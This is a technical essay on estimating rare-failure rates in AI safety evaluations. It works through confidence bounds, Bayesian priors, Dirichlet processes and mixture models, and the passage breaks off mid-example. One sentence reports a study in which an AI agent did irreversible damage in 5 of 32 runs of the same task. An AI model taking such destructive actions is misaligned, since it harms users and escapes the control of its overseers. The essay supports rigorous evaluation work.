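# Estimating rare-failure rates in AI evaluations with nonparametric Bayesian methods

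## Why rare failures are hard to measure with a limited sample

Developers test an AI system on a limited number of runs before they release it. Users then run it far more often, so failures too rare to appear in the test can happen every day. Estimating rare-failure rates means inferring from the test how often the released system will do something seriously wrong, such as giving usable instructions for a weapon or deleting a customer's database.

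If one request in a million ends badly, an evaluation of a few thousand runs will almost certainly show no failures. But OpenAI alone has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each of them made one request a day, that failure rate would produce about a thousand bad outcomes daily.

Nonparametric Bayesian methods estimate the whole distribution of outcomes without fixing its shape in advance, then use the tail of that distribution to estimate the rate of rare failures. Evaluators use them because the simplest method, counting failures, has limits when the sample is small.

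### Failure rates and risk scores

The failure rate is the probability that one run, on an input picked at random from a stated distribution, ends in the failure of interest. Because the distribution is part of the definition, random sampling supports claims about that distribution only. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a proposal for testing AI systems, has testers model how probable each class of input is and re-weight existing test results to match. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) note in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that a model's errors can all fall on a small set of tasks that the evaluator never tried.

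Many evaluations record more than pass or fail. For instance, a grader might rate the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100. This rating is a risk score, which measures how close a run came to failure. The tail rate is the probability that the score exceeds the failure threshold. If the threshold is 99, an evaluator who keeps only the pass/fail verdicts cannot distinguish a run that scored 2 from one that scored 98.

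### The bound after a clean record

Suppose that n independent runs all pass. If the true failure rate is p, each run passes with probability 1 − p, and the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. A high rate makes a clean record unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out every rate at which a clean record would turn up less than 5% of the time, so the largest surviving rate solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

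This is the exact 95% upper confidence bound. For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so the bound is close to 3/n. With n = 1,000, the exact value is 0.00299 and the approximation is 0.003. Doctors have used this approximation for decades and call it the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995).

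An upper confidence bound is computed by a rule whose result is at or above the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples, whatever that rate is. After 1,000 clean runs, no rule with 95% coverage can give a bound below about 0.003. Suppose a rule gave 0.001. If the true rate were 0.002, a clean record would still occur 13.5% of the time, so the bound would be too low more often than the 5% that 95% coverage allows.

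The formula can also be used to find the number of clean runs needed to support a claim about a failure rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated this number for rates down to one in 100,000. The table extends the calculation to one in a million, which requires about three million clean runs. The last column shows how often a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench, would produce no failures at each rate.

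| True failure rate | Clean runs needed to rule it out at 95% | Chance that 520 runs show no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 2,996,000 | 99.9% |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, so a test with no failures gives an upper bound of 0.14% on the failure rate. That bound is useful for common kinds of harm. But the result is hardly evidence against a failure that occurs once in 100,000 items, because a system with that failure rate would pass the whole test 98% of the time.

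Published upper bounds sometimes differ from 3/n, usually for harmless reasons. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) found no false alarms among 20 components and reported an upper limit of 0.139 rather than 0.15, because 3/n is a rough approximation for samples that small. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) found none of the behaviour it looked for in 300 model outputs and gave an interval from 0 to 1.2%, where 3/n gives 1%. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is about 3.7/n.

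### What counts as a run

The formula assumes independent runs, but test suites often violate this assumption because their writers produce many prompts from a few templates. A model that passes one variant will probably pass the others from the same template. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A thousand clean runs then carry about as much information as 294 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%. Kaur treats the correction as a first approximation and prefers a model that represents the clustering directly. By the same reasoning, a hundred probes from one expert count as a single trial if each is adapted to the last reply.

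Running each prompt several times also makes failure rates harder to measure if results are reported only per prompt. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, one of Kaur's examples, reported four flagged prompts out of 328, but the testers had sampled five responses per prompt. Readers can use these figures to estimate the share of prompts that cause problems, but the card does not give the share of responses that are problematic, which is the rate users would encounter.

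A few repeated runs of a prompt reveal little about its per-prompt failure probability, which is the chance that a model fails on that prompt in any one run. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure in three samples. By the exact formula, three samples without a failure rule out only per-prompt failure probabilities above 63%. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an AI agent did irreversible damage in 5 of 32 runs of the same task, so an auditor who ran the task once would have missed the problem 84% of the time.

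### The same record in Bayesian terms

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution for the analyst's beliefs about the failure rate before the test. The analyst multiplies the prior at each possible rate by the probability of the data at that rate, then rescales the results to total one, which gives the posterior. A 95% credible bound is the value that the failure rate falls below with 95% posterior probability.

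Beta distributions are convenient priors for a single failure rate p. The density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). Each pass multiplies the density by 1 − p and each failure multiplies it by p, so k failures in n runs turn Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The prior acts like a + b earlier runs, of which a failed.

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all failure rates between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After n clean runs, the posterior is Beta(1, n + 1), and the posterior probability that the rate exceeds x is (1 − x)^(n+1). Setting this probability to 0.05 gives a 95% upper credible bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which equals the 95% upper confidence bound after n + 1 clean runs. For n = 1,000, the credible bound is 0.002988 and the confidence bound is 0.002991.

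The two bounds are nearly identical but mean different things. The confidence bound comes from a rule that, over many evaluations, gives a bound at or above the true failure rate at least as often as the stated confidence level. It doesn't give a probability that this particular system's failure rate is below the bound. The credible bound does, but that probability is conditional on the prior, as *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* explains for medical trials, and a different prior would give a different bound.

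In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) compared several priors that statisticians call noninformative and showed how much the choice matters when there are no failures. One of them, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.0019 after 1,000 runs without a failure, well below 0.003. With a Beta(a, a) prior, the bound approaches zero as a approaches zero, whatever the sample size.

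Winkler and colleagues' main example is a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject before a scan. The old agent caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one had caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's rate. They instead chose a prior with its mean at the old agent's rate and 95% of its weight below five times that rate, and got a bound of 0.11%. They argue that this answer is more honest, because a uniform prior puts half its weight on reaction rates above 50%, which no radiologist would believe. The argument is persuasive when a similar product has a long record, but it is much less clear where such a prior would come from for a new AI system and a kind of failure that nobody has yet observed.

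They also warn against treating an upper bound as a forecast. The best prediction for the next run is the posterior mean, which under a uniform prior is 1/(n + 2) after n clean runs. For n = 1,000, that is about one in a thousand, or about a million expected failures in a billion runs. Few people would accept that forecast for every kind of catastrophic failure, and the 1,000 clean runs do little to correct it.

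### Testing that a capability is absent

The current statement of the pass/fail test comes from Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference. Evaluators can show that a model is able to do something dangerous by making it do so once. Showing that it cannot, or does so only very rarely, requires a threshold p₀. The evaluator then asks whether k successes in n independent trials justify rejecting the hypothesis that the true rate is p₀ or higher. (A "success" for the model here is a failure in the sense used above.)

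When k = 0, the test amounts to solving the confidence bound for the number of trials, and the table above gives the resulting sample sizes. Each observed event increases the number of trials required. For a threshold of one in 1,000, an evaluator needs 2,995 trials if no event occurs, about 4,740 if one occurs, and about 6,290 if two occur.

Those are the smallest samples that can support the conclusion, and a model whose true failure rate is below the threshold may still fail the test. If the true rate is half the threshold, 2,995 trials produce no failures only 22% of the time. For an 80% chance of reaching the right conclusion, the evaluator needs about 19,400 trials and a rule that allows up to twelve failures. A test is underpowered when it has little chance of detecting what it was designed to detect. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and judged that several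 widely cited reports of models lacking a capability were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

They also propose a sequential test, in which the evaluator updates a running likelihood ratio after every trial and stops once the evidence is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this reduces the number of trials by up to 40% on average. Only larger designs, such as the one with 19,400 trials, can be shortened this way. At a threshold of one in 1,000, an evaluator who declared absence after fewer than 2,995 clean trials would exceed the 5% error rate under any stopping rule.

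Testing several capabilities at once requires more trials for each one. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for multiple tests, divides the permitted error rate by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities, each one needs about 5,300 trials without a failure instead of 2,995.

### Claims below 3/n

A pass/fail record of n trials can, on its own, support claims about failure rates only down to about 3/n. Claiming a lower rate requires extra information, such as a prior, continuous scores or an assumption about the shape of the tail.

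A strong prior can produce a low bound on the failure rate even from a small sample. If the analyst starts from a Beta(1, b) prior and sees no failures in n runs, the 95% upper credible bound is about 3/(n + b). To claim a rate below one in a million from 1,000 clean runs, b must be about three million. The prior then has the same effect as three million imagined clean runs, and the 1,000 actual runs make up about 0.03% of the total.

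Kaur points out that a stricter judge, one that flags borderline answers, counts more events and can make a category of harm measurable with a feasible test. Recording a risk score for every run adds even more data because it captures every near miss. But near misses inform an estimate of the failure rate only under an assumption that links moderately high scores to extreme ones.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 runs score above 10, that failure begins at 1,000, and that the tail beyond 10 falls off as x^(−a). The exponent a is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. The tail rate at 1,000 is then 0.01 × 100^(−a), which is one in 10,000 if a = 1, one in a million if a = 2, and one in 100 million if a = 3. Ten scores are too few to distinguish these cases, because an estimate of a = 2 from ten scores has a standard error of about 0.6, and moving a by that much either way changes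 the tail rate from about 2 in 100,000 to 5 in 100 million. These figures all assume that the power law is correct.

### Why leave the shape open

A parametric model fixes the family of curves before seeing the data. A normal distribution, for example, has two adjustable numbers, its mean and its spread. A nonparametric model has no fixed number of parameters, and its complexity can grow as data accumulate. (The name is misleading, because such a model may have a great many parameters.)

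Fixing a parametric family has advantages when the family is correct. NIST, the US standards institute, compared generalized linear mixed models, a parametric type of regression, with a regression-free analysis of benchmark scores. When the regression models were well specified, they gave similar estimates of accuracy and estimated the uncertainty more efficiently, but they required more assumptions about the data.

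Assuming the wrong family of distributions can badly distort an estimate of a rare-failure rate. Suppose 99% of runs produce risk scores around 0, and the other 1%, which trigger a separate failure mode, produce scores around 6. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and failure begins at 8. The true failure rate is then about 2.3 in 10,000. In 1,000 runs, about ten scores would come from the upper group, and probably none would pass 8. An analyst who fitted a single normal distribution with the correct overall mean and variance would estimate a failure rate of about 5 in a trillion, which is too low by a factor of roughly 50 million. A model that can add a second peak around the ten high scores could come much closer.

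AI systems probably fail in several distinct ways, and evaluators seldom know in advance how many there are or how the scores from each will be distributed. The Dirichlet process, a prior over probability distributions, lets an analyst model the scores without fixing the number of humps in their distribution. Above the highest observed score, however, there are no data, so the estimate depends on the model's assumptions.

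## Exact calculations with a Dirichlet process prior

*A Bayesian Analysis of Some Nonparametric Problems* (Ferguson, 1973) introduced the Dirichlet process to meet two conflicting demands on a prior. It should allow a very wide range of distributions, and the analyst should still be able to calculate the posterior. For a failure rate, the calculation takes only a few lines, but with ordinary-looking settings it gives a bound that nobody should believe.

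### The finite-partition definition

The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. Suppose a grader sorts runs into harmless, borderline and failing, with unknown probabilities y₁, y₂ and y₃. The density of Dirichlet(a₁, a₂, a₃) is proportional to

y₁^(a₁−1) × y₂^(a₂−1) × y₃^(a₃−1).

As with the Beta distribution, each observed run adds one to the parameter of its category. Merging two categories adds their parameters, so if harmless and borderline runs both count as passes, the failure probability follows Beta(a₃, a₁ + a₂).

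A Dirichlet process extends this to every possible set of categories at once. It has two settings: a base distribution G₀, which is the analyst's prior guess at the distribution of scores, and a concentration parameter α, which says how many observations that guess is worth. Let P be the true, unknown distribution of risk scores, and cut the range of scores into any finite number of pieces B₁, …, B_k. P follows a Dirichlet process if, for every such cut,

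(P(B₁), …, P(B_k)) follows Dirichlet(αG₀(B₁), …, αG₀(B_k)).

The merging rule keeps these requirements consistent, because applying the definition directly to a coarse partition gives the same distribution as adding up the probabilities of the pieces in a finer one.

The simplest partition divides outcomes into passes and failures. If the base distribution assigns probability p₀ to failure, the prior for the failure rate is Beta(αp₀, α(1 − p₀)), with mean p₀ and variance p₀(1 − p₀)/(α + 1). A larger α concentrates this prior more tightly around p₀. If p₀ is zero, the model rules out failures before the test begins.

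### Breaking a stick

The definition lists properties of P but doesn't show how to generate it. *A Constructive Definition of Dirichlet Priors* (Sethuraman, 1994) gives a method, now called stick-breaking. We start with a stick of length one, which represents the total probability. We break off a random fraction drawn from Beta(1, α) and assign that piece to a score drawn from the base distribution. We then repeat this on the remaining stick indefinitely, drawing a new fraction and a new score each time. Each score's probability is the length of its piece.

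Here is how a draw might begin with α = 1, for which every fraction between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

| Break | Fraction taken | Score from the base distribution | Probability of that score | Stick left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 12 | 0.420 | 0.580 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3 | 0.412 | 0.168 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 31 | 0.025 | 0.143 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 8 | 0.086 | 0.057 |

After four breaks, four scores hold 94% of the probability, and infinitely many others share the rest. The result is always a set of separate spikes, even when the base distribution is a smooth curve. With α = 1,000, each break takes only about 0.1% of the remaining stick, so there are many small spikes that together follow the base distribution closely.

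Ferguson's paper already contained a similar construction, but with the pieces sorted from largest to smallest, which makes them much harder to work with. In a 2017 talk, *The origins of the stick breaking representation for Dirichlet priors*, Sethuraman recalled finding the unsorted version in 1978, sixteen years before he published it in full.

### Drawing runs from an urn

An analyst can also generate scores without first producing the distribution behind them. Blackwell and MacQueen (1973), in *Ferguson Distributions Via Polya Urn Schemes*, described an urn to which each draw adds another ball of the colour just drawn. In terms of scores, the rule after n runs is:

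- with probability α/(α + n), draw a new score from the base distribution;
- otherwise, pick one of the n earlier runs at random and repeat its score.

Take α = 1 again. The first score has to be new, say 12. The second is new with probability 1/2, say 3. The third is new with probability 1/3 and repeats 12 or 3 with probability 1/3 each. If it repeats 12, then the fourth is 12 with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4 and new with probability 1/4. Blackwell and MacQueen proved that the shares in the urn settle down to a random set of spikes, that this limit follows a Dirichlet process, and that the runs are independent draws from it once the limit is known. Miller (2018), in *An elementary derivation of the Chinese restaurant process from Sethuraman's stick-breaking process*, gets from the stick to the urn without measure theory. (The Chinese restaurant process is the same rule with customers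 choosing tables.)

A Dirichlet process prior makes exact ties too common for finely graded scores. With α = 1, the expected number of distinct scores in 1,000 runs of the urn is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5, whereas a grader who scores to several decimal places would produce hundreds. Ferguson warned that, because of this weakness, a Bayesian test of uniformity against a Dirichlet process alternative rejects uniformity only if two observations are exactly equal. Analysts who want smooth distributions therefore replace each spike with a kernel, a small bell curve or similar shape.

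### The posterior

Updating is easy because the rule for a finite set of categories carries over. For any cut of the range, each observed score adds one to the parameter of the piece it falls in. This holds for every cut, so the posterior is again a Dirichlet process. Its concentration parameter is α + n, and its new base distribution is

α/(α + n) × (old base distribution) + n/(α + n) × (observed distribution),

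where the observed distribution puts probability 1/n on each of the n scores. This weighted average is also the best prediction for the next run, and it matches the urn rule term by term. Antoniak (1974), in *Mixtures of Dirichlet Processes with Applications to Bayesian Nonparametric Problems*, described α as a kind of "prior sample size". With α = 1 and 1,000 runs, the prior guess keeps a weight of 1/1,001.

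Sethuraman's proof uses a property of Dirichlet distributions that also splits each draw from the posterior into two parts. The first part is a new draw from the prior, weighted by a share D drawn from Beta(α, n). The second part divides the remaining probability, 1 − D, at random among the observed scores. If every observed score is a pass, any probability of failure comes from the first part.

The posterior for the failure rate also doesn't depend on how close the other runs came to failing. Antoniak cites a result of Doksum and Fabius that the Dirichlet process is essentially the only prior for which the posterior probability of a region depends on how many observations fall in it and not on where they fall. If failure begins at a score of 99, a thousand runs that all scored 2 give the same posterior for the failure rate as a thousand that all scored 98, so recording scores to make use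 of near misses doesn't improve the estimate with this prior.

### The bound after 1,000 clean runs

With no failures in n runs, the prior Beta(αp₀, α(1 − p₀)) becomes

Beta(αp₀, α(1 − p₀) + n), with mean αp₀/(α + n).

With α = 1, p₀ = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the posterior is Beta(0.001, 1,000.999), and its mean is about one in a million. The urn gives the same answer, because the next run is a new draw with probability 1/1,001 and a new draw is a failure with probability 1/1,000. The mean is exactly proportional to p₀, so an analyst who started from p₀ = 0.01 would get about one in 100,000 from the same test.

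The credible bound looks much stranger. Write a for αp₀. When a and x are both small, the posterior probability that the failure rate lies below x is close to ((α + n)x)^a / Γ(1 + a), where Γ is the gamma function. Setting this to 0.95 and solving for x gives

x ≈ 0.56 × 0.95^(1/a) / (α + n).

Here 1/a is 1,000, and 0.95^1,000 is about 5 × 10^−23. The 95% credible bound is therefore about 3 × 10^−26. At that rate, a service with a billion runs a day would fail on average once in about 90 trillion years. The pass/fail bound from the same 1,000 runs is 0.003, which is higher by a factor of 10^23.

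Raising the credible level from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the bound by about 10^22, to about 2.6 × 10^−4. Under a uniform prior on the failure rate, the same change multiplies the bound by only 2.3.

This happens because the posterior density near zero is proportional to p^(−0.999), which puts almost all the probability right next to zero and spreads a small remainder over rates large enough to matter. The posterior probability that the failure rate exceeds one in 10,000 is only 0.18%, so a 95% upper bound excludes all of those rates, even though they contribute 90% of the mean.

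Stick-breaking explains this shape. Each score drawn from the base distribution has a one in 1,000 chance of being a failure, so the first 51 scores contain no failure 95% of the time. The remaining stick is then typically about e^(−51), or 7 × 10^−23, long, and any failures drawn later can have at most that much probability in total. Before any runs, the prior's 95% bound on the failure rate is already 5 × 10^−23. The thousand runs without a failure lower it by a factor of about 1,800.

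A heavy-tailed base distribution does not solve the problem. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference* (Ferguson, Phadia and Tiwari) reviews a theorem by Doss and Sellke on the tails of distributions drawn from a Dirichlet process. If the base distribution's tail falls off as x^(−2), the tail of a drawn distribution eventually lies below exp(−x²/(2 ln x)²), which shrinks far faster. The average over many draws still has the heavy tail because a few draws with large failure rates raise it.

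In tests where the true rate is known, intervals from such priors often miss it. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) examined a prior with α = 10 and a mean of 0.001. Even when the true rate equaled the prior mean, the 95% intervals contained it only around 10% of the time. In a test of 100 runs, for example, a true rate of 0.001 produces no failures 90% of the time. The interval then ends at about 0.00003, because nearly all of the prior's probability lies far below its mean.

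### How the bound depends on α

Now set α to 1,000 and leave everything else alone. The prior becomes Beta(1, 999), which is equivalent to a uniform prior followed by 998 imagined clean runs. The posterior is Beta(1, 1,999), its mean is one in 2,000, and the 95% credible bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/1,999) ≈ 0.0015.

This is half the pass/fail bound, because the prior has the same effect as roughly 1,000 more clean runs. The table repeats the calculation for other values of α, always with p₀ = 0.001 and 1,000 clean runs.

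| α | Posterior mean | 95% credible bound | 99.9% credible bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10^−6 | 3 × 10^−26 | 2.6 × 10^−4 |
| 10 | 9.9 × 10^−6 | 3.3 × 10^−6 | 1.5 × 10^−3 |
| 100 | 9.1 × 10^−5 | 5.3 × 10^−4 | 3.1 × 10^−3 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 × 10^−4 | 1.5 × 10^−3 | 3.4 × 10^−3 |
| 10,000 | 9.1 × 10^−4 | 1.4 × 10^−3 | 2.1 × 10^−3 |

For α = 1 and α = 10, the 95% bound is below the posterior mean, which is a useful warning sign. This happens whenever αp₀ is less than about 0.014. For the largest values of α in the table, all the figures move towards 0.001, the p₀ that the analyst chose at the start.

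So the choice of α needs a justification. *Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Bootstrapping* (Hjort, 1991) gives a good one for the special case where m earlier measurements came from the same distribution. The analyst can then set α = m and build the base distribution from those measurements. A developer with 1,000 earlier runs of the same system on the same inputs could therefore defend α = 1,000, although p₀ would still depend on how the developer extrapolated from those runs to the region of failure.

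Without such a record, an analyst might estimate α from the new data. The maximum likelihood estimate uses only the number of distinct values, which Hjort counts among the "less satisfying" properties of the Dirichlet process. If all the scores differ, the estimate is infinite and the data lose all influence. Hjort prefers to compare the observed distribution with the base distribution and choose a small α when they disagree. One version takes the squared gap between the two cumulative distributions and averages it over the base distribution. The expected value is

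(1/(6n)) × (1 + (n − 1)/(α + 1)).

For n = 1,000, a gap of 0.083 points to α = 1 and a gap of 0.00033 points to α = 1,000.

That is sensible for estimating a mean or a median, but it works badly for rare failures. The failure region has only 0.1% of the weight in the average, so ordinary scores largely determine α. If the base distribution fits those scores poorly, α comes out small and the 95% bound on the failure rate drops towards zero, even though a poor fit should make the analyst less confident that failures are rare.

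### The Bayesian bootstrap

Letting α shrink to zero removes the base distribution and gives the Bayesian bootstrap, which *The Bayesian Bootstrap* (Rubin, 1981) proposed as a counterpart to the ordinary bootstrap. The ordinary bootstrap resamples the observed data many times and recalculates the quantity of interest each time. Rubin's version keeps every observation and gives it a random weight. The weights are n draws from an exponential distribution, each divided by their total.

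These weights apply only to scores observed in the test. If no run failed, every repetition therefore gives a failure rate of exactly zero, and the credible bound is zero at any level, whether the test had ten runs or ten million. Rubin recognized this problem, writing in the abstract that both kinds of bootstrap rest on "somewhat peculiar model assumptions". Aitkin (2008), in *Applications of the Bayesian Bootstrap in Finite Population Inference*, quotes Rubin asking whether it is reasonable to assume that the sample contains every possible value.

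The method works well for other purposes. Aitkin drew 1,000 samples of 40 family incomes from a real population of 648 families and calculated 95% intervals for the mean from each sample. The Bayesian bootstrap intervals contained the true mean 92.7% of the time, compared with 94.5% for the standard interval that assumes a normal distribution. Giving some prior weight to unobserved incomes within the sample's range made the coverage slightly worse. Mean income depends mostly on common values, and a sample of 40 families includes enough of them.

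Hjort proved more generally that, for smooth quantities and large samples, five methods give nearly the same interval: the exact Dirichlet process posterior, Hjort's approximation to it, Rubin's bootstrap, the ordinary bootstrap and the classical formula. For a failure rate, the classical 95% interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share of failures. But when no failures are observed, this interval contains only zero. The theorem describes what happens as the sample grows while the true distribution stays fixed, so it does not show that the interval is reliable when the sample is still too small to contain a failure. Hjort similarly cautions that his own approximation is accurate for a probability only if that probability is not too close to zero or one.

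The Dirichlet prior in the limit α → 0, which Ferguson called "noninformative" in quotation marks, is informative about the failure rate. As α shrinks, the prior for the failure rate, Beta(αp₀, α(1 − p₀)), puts probability of about 1 − p₀ near zero and about p₀ near one. With p₀ = 0.001, the analyst is 99.9% sure that the system practically never fails and 0.1% sure that it practically always does. After one run without a failure, the analyst is almost certain that the system practically never fails.

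*Approximation of improper priors* (2013) shows that, under a different definition of convergence, such a sequence of Beta priors also converges to the Haldane prior, whose density is 1/(p(1 − p)). This density integrates to infinity, so it isn't a probability distribution, and after a failure-free record the posterior integrates to infinity too. Aitkin notes that using the Haldane prior in the bootstrap amounts to giving unobserved values a prior probability of zero.

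### A prior placed directly on the failure rate

A Bayesian can reply that the collapse comes from one particular prior. With α = 1 and p₀ = 0.001, the prior gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 5 × 10^−23. The analyst didn't intend this, but chose a prior for the whole distribution of scores and accepted whatever it implied for the failure rate. The remedy is to choose a prior for the failure rate itself.

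A uniform prior is one choice. Its posterior has no infinite spike at zero, so 1,000 clean runs give the familiar bound of about 0.003. (An interval that leaves 2.5% at each end, which *The Bayesian Way* (2025) derives, would start at about 0.000025 and so exclude a failure rate of zero after a test with no failures. For this question the one-sided bound is the better choice.)

The analyst can do this and still use the Dirichlet process. Kessler, Hoff and Dunson (2012), in *Marginally Specified Priors for Nonparametric Bayesian Estimation*, place an informative prior on a few chosen quantities and a nonparametric prior on everything else, given those quantities. Here the chosen quantity is the failure rate. Antoniak had already shown that if the probability of a region is fixed, the distribution within that region is still a Dirichlet process. So the analyst can draw the failure rate from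 a uniform prior, then draw the distributions of passing and failing scores from two separate Dirichlet processes. The posterior for the failure rate is Beta(1, n + 1), the same as if the test had recorded only passes and failures.

I find no flaw in this reply as far as it goes, but it gives up the reason for modelling the scores.

The posterior for the failure rate is the same whether the passing runs scored 2 or 98, so the pass/fail limit of about 3/n applies again unless the analyst chooses a more optimistic prior.

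The analyst also has to decide in advance which threshold matters. Suppose the base distribution treats half of all failures as catastrophic. With α = 1 and p₀ = 0.001, the Dirichlet process for failing scores has a concentration parameter of 0.001, and the catastrophic share of failures has the prior Beta(0.0005, 0.0005). Under this prior, the share has a 99.8% probability of being below 1% or above 99%. The strange behaviour now affects the rate of catastrophic failures instead of the failure rate, and removing it there requires another direct prior.

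A score of 98 raises the estimated probability of a score above 99 only if the model treats neighbouring scores as related. A Dirichlet process does not do this on its own, but adding a kernel makes it do so.

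## How a Dirichlet process mixture turns scores into a tail rate

A kernel spreads each spike of a Dirichlet process draw into a small curve, so a score also adds probability to the values around it. With a normal kernel that has a standard deviation of 1, a spike at 98 puts 16% of its probability above 99. One run that scored 98 among 1,000 runs then adds about 1.6 in 10,000 to the estimated rate of scores above 99, while a run that scored 2 adds almost nothing.

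The kernel also solves the problem of ties. In a mixture, the spikes are at values of the kernel's parameters, such as its centre and width. Runs that share a spike belong to the same component, but their scores can all differ. With α = 1, the prior mean is seven or eight components in 1,000 runs, which is reasonable for many sets of scores.

### The model in three lines

Neal (2000), in *Markov Chain Sampling Methods for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models*, writes the whole model as three statements about the scores y₁, …, yₙ:

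yᵢ given θᵢ follows F(θᵢ)

θᵢ given G follows G

G follows DP(G₀, α)

The last line draws a mixing distribution G from a Dirichlet process with base distribution G₀ and concentration parameter α. The middle line picks kernel parameters θᵢ for each run from G, and the first line draws the run's score from the kernel F with those parameters. G consists of spikes with weights w₁, w₂, … at parameter values θ₁, θ₂, …, so the density of the scores is

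f(y) = w₁f(y | θ₁) + w₂f(y | θ₂) + …,

a sum of infinitely many kernels, most of them with tiny weights. Before the analyst sees any scores, two runs share a component with probability 1/(1 + α).

The base distribution G₀ now describes kernel parameters instead of scores. The probability of failure in a component not yet seen in the test is the kernel's tail probability beyond the threshold u, averaged over parameters drawn from G₀. This average, S₀(u), replaces the p₀ of the plain Dirichlet process.

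### Fitting the model with Algorithm 8

An exact calculation would have to consider every way of grouping the scores into components. There are 21,147 ways to group nine scores and about 52 trillion to group twenty. Analysts therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves at random from one grouping to another and, in the long run, visits each in proportion to its posterior probability.

Neal's Algorithm 8 is one such method. It first goes through the scores one at a time and reassigns each:

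1. Take the score out of its component and count how many other scores each component holds.
2. Draw m candidate components from the base distribution. If the score was alone in its component, keep that component as one of the m candidates.
3. Give each occupied component a weight equal to its number of other scores times the kernel density at this score. Give each candidate a weight of α/m times the kernel density at this score.
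4. Pick a component with probability proportional to these weights, then discard any that are empty.

Neal tested several algorithms on nine numbers. Five lie between −1.48 and −1.02, and the other four are 0.14, 0.51, 0.53 and 0.78. He used a normal kernel with a standard deviation of 0.1, a standard normal base distribution for its centre, and α = 1. Suppose 0.51 and 0.53 share a component centred at 0.52, 0.78 is alone in a component centred at 0.75, and m is 2. To reassign 0.78, the sampler keeps the component at 0.75 as one candidate and draws another, say at −0.30. Leaving out a factor common to all the densities, the pair at 0.52 gets a weight of 2 × 0.034 = 0.068, the candidate at 0.75 gets 0.5 × 0.956 = 0.478, and the other components get almost no weight. The sampler therefore moves 0.78 in with the pair 12% of the time and leaves it on its own 88% of the time.

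After reassigning all the scores, the sampler draws new parameters for each component from their posterior given that component's scores. For the pair at 0.51 and 0.53, the new centre comes from a normal distribution with mean 0.517 and standard deviation 0.071.

The last step updates α. Once the number of occupied components k is known, the rest of the sorting adds no information about α. *Bayesian Density Estimation and Inference Using Mixtures* (Escobar and West, 1995) gives a simple method for a Gamma prior with shape a and rate b. The sampler draws a helper variable η from Beta(α + 1, n), then draws a new α from a Gamma distribution with rate b − log η and shape a + k or a + k − 1. The odds of the larger shape are (a + k − 1) to n(b − log η). With nine scores in five components, a = 2, b = 4 and η = 0.18, the sampler uses a shape of 6 about 90% of the time, and the average α for that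 shape is 1.05.

Algorithm 8 is useful here because many kernels suited to risk scores lack a conjugate base distribution, one for which the needed integrals have simple formulas. Older samplers had to integrate the kernel over the base distribution whenever they considered a new component. One shortcut estimated this integral from a few random draws, but Neal showed that it can make the chain converge to the wrong distribution. Algorithm 8 converges to the correct one for any m, though it can be slow to find a good component for an isolated high score because few draws from a broad base distribution land near that score.

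### From posterior draws to a tail rate

Each pass of the sampler yields k occupied components, with n₁, …, n_k scores and parameters θ₁, …, θ_k. The analyst still needs the components' weights and the share of probability that belongs to components with no scores yet. A theorem in Ishwaran and James (2001), *Gibbs Sampling Methods for Stick-Breaking Priors*, gives both in one step for the Dirichlet process:

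(p₁, …, p_k, p_new) follows Dirichlet(n₁, …, n_k, α).

Write S(u | θ) for the part of a kernel that lies beyond the failure threshold u. The tail rate for this draw is

p₁S(u | θ₁) + … + p_kS(u | θ_k) + p_new × S*(u).

Here S*(u) is the tail of a fresh mixture, which the analyst generates by stick-breaking from the original base distribution with the same α. Repeating this for every saved draw gives a sample from the posterior of the tail rate, and the sample's 95th percentile is the 95% upper credible bound.

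Take the earlier example of 1,000 runs, in which about 990 scores lie around 0, ten lie around 6, both groups have a standard deviation of 1, and failure begins at 8. Suppose the model uses normal kernels with the correct width, and the base distribution for their centres is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. With α = 1 and components centred at 0 and 6, the average contributions are:

- the main group: 990/1,001 × 6 × 10^−16, which is negligible;
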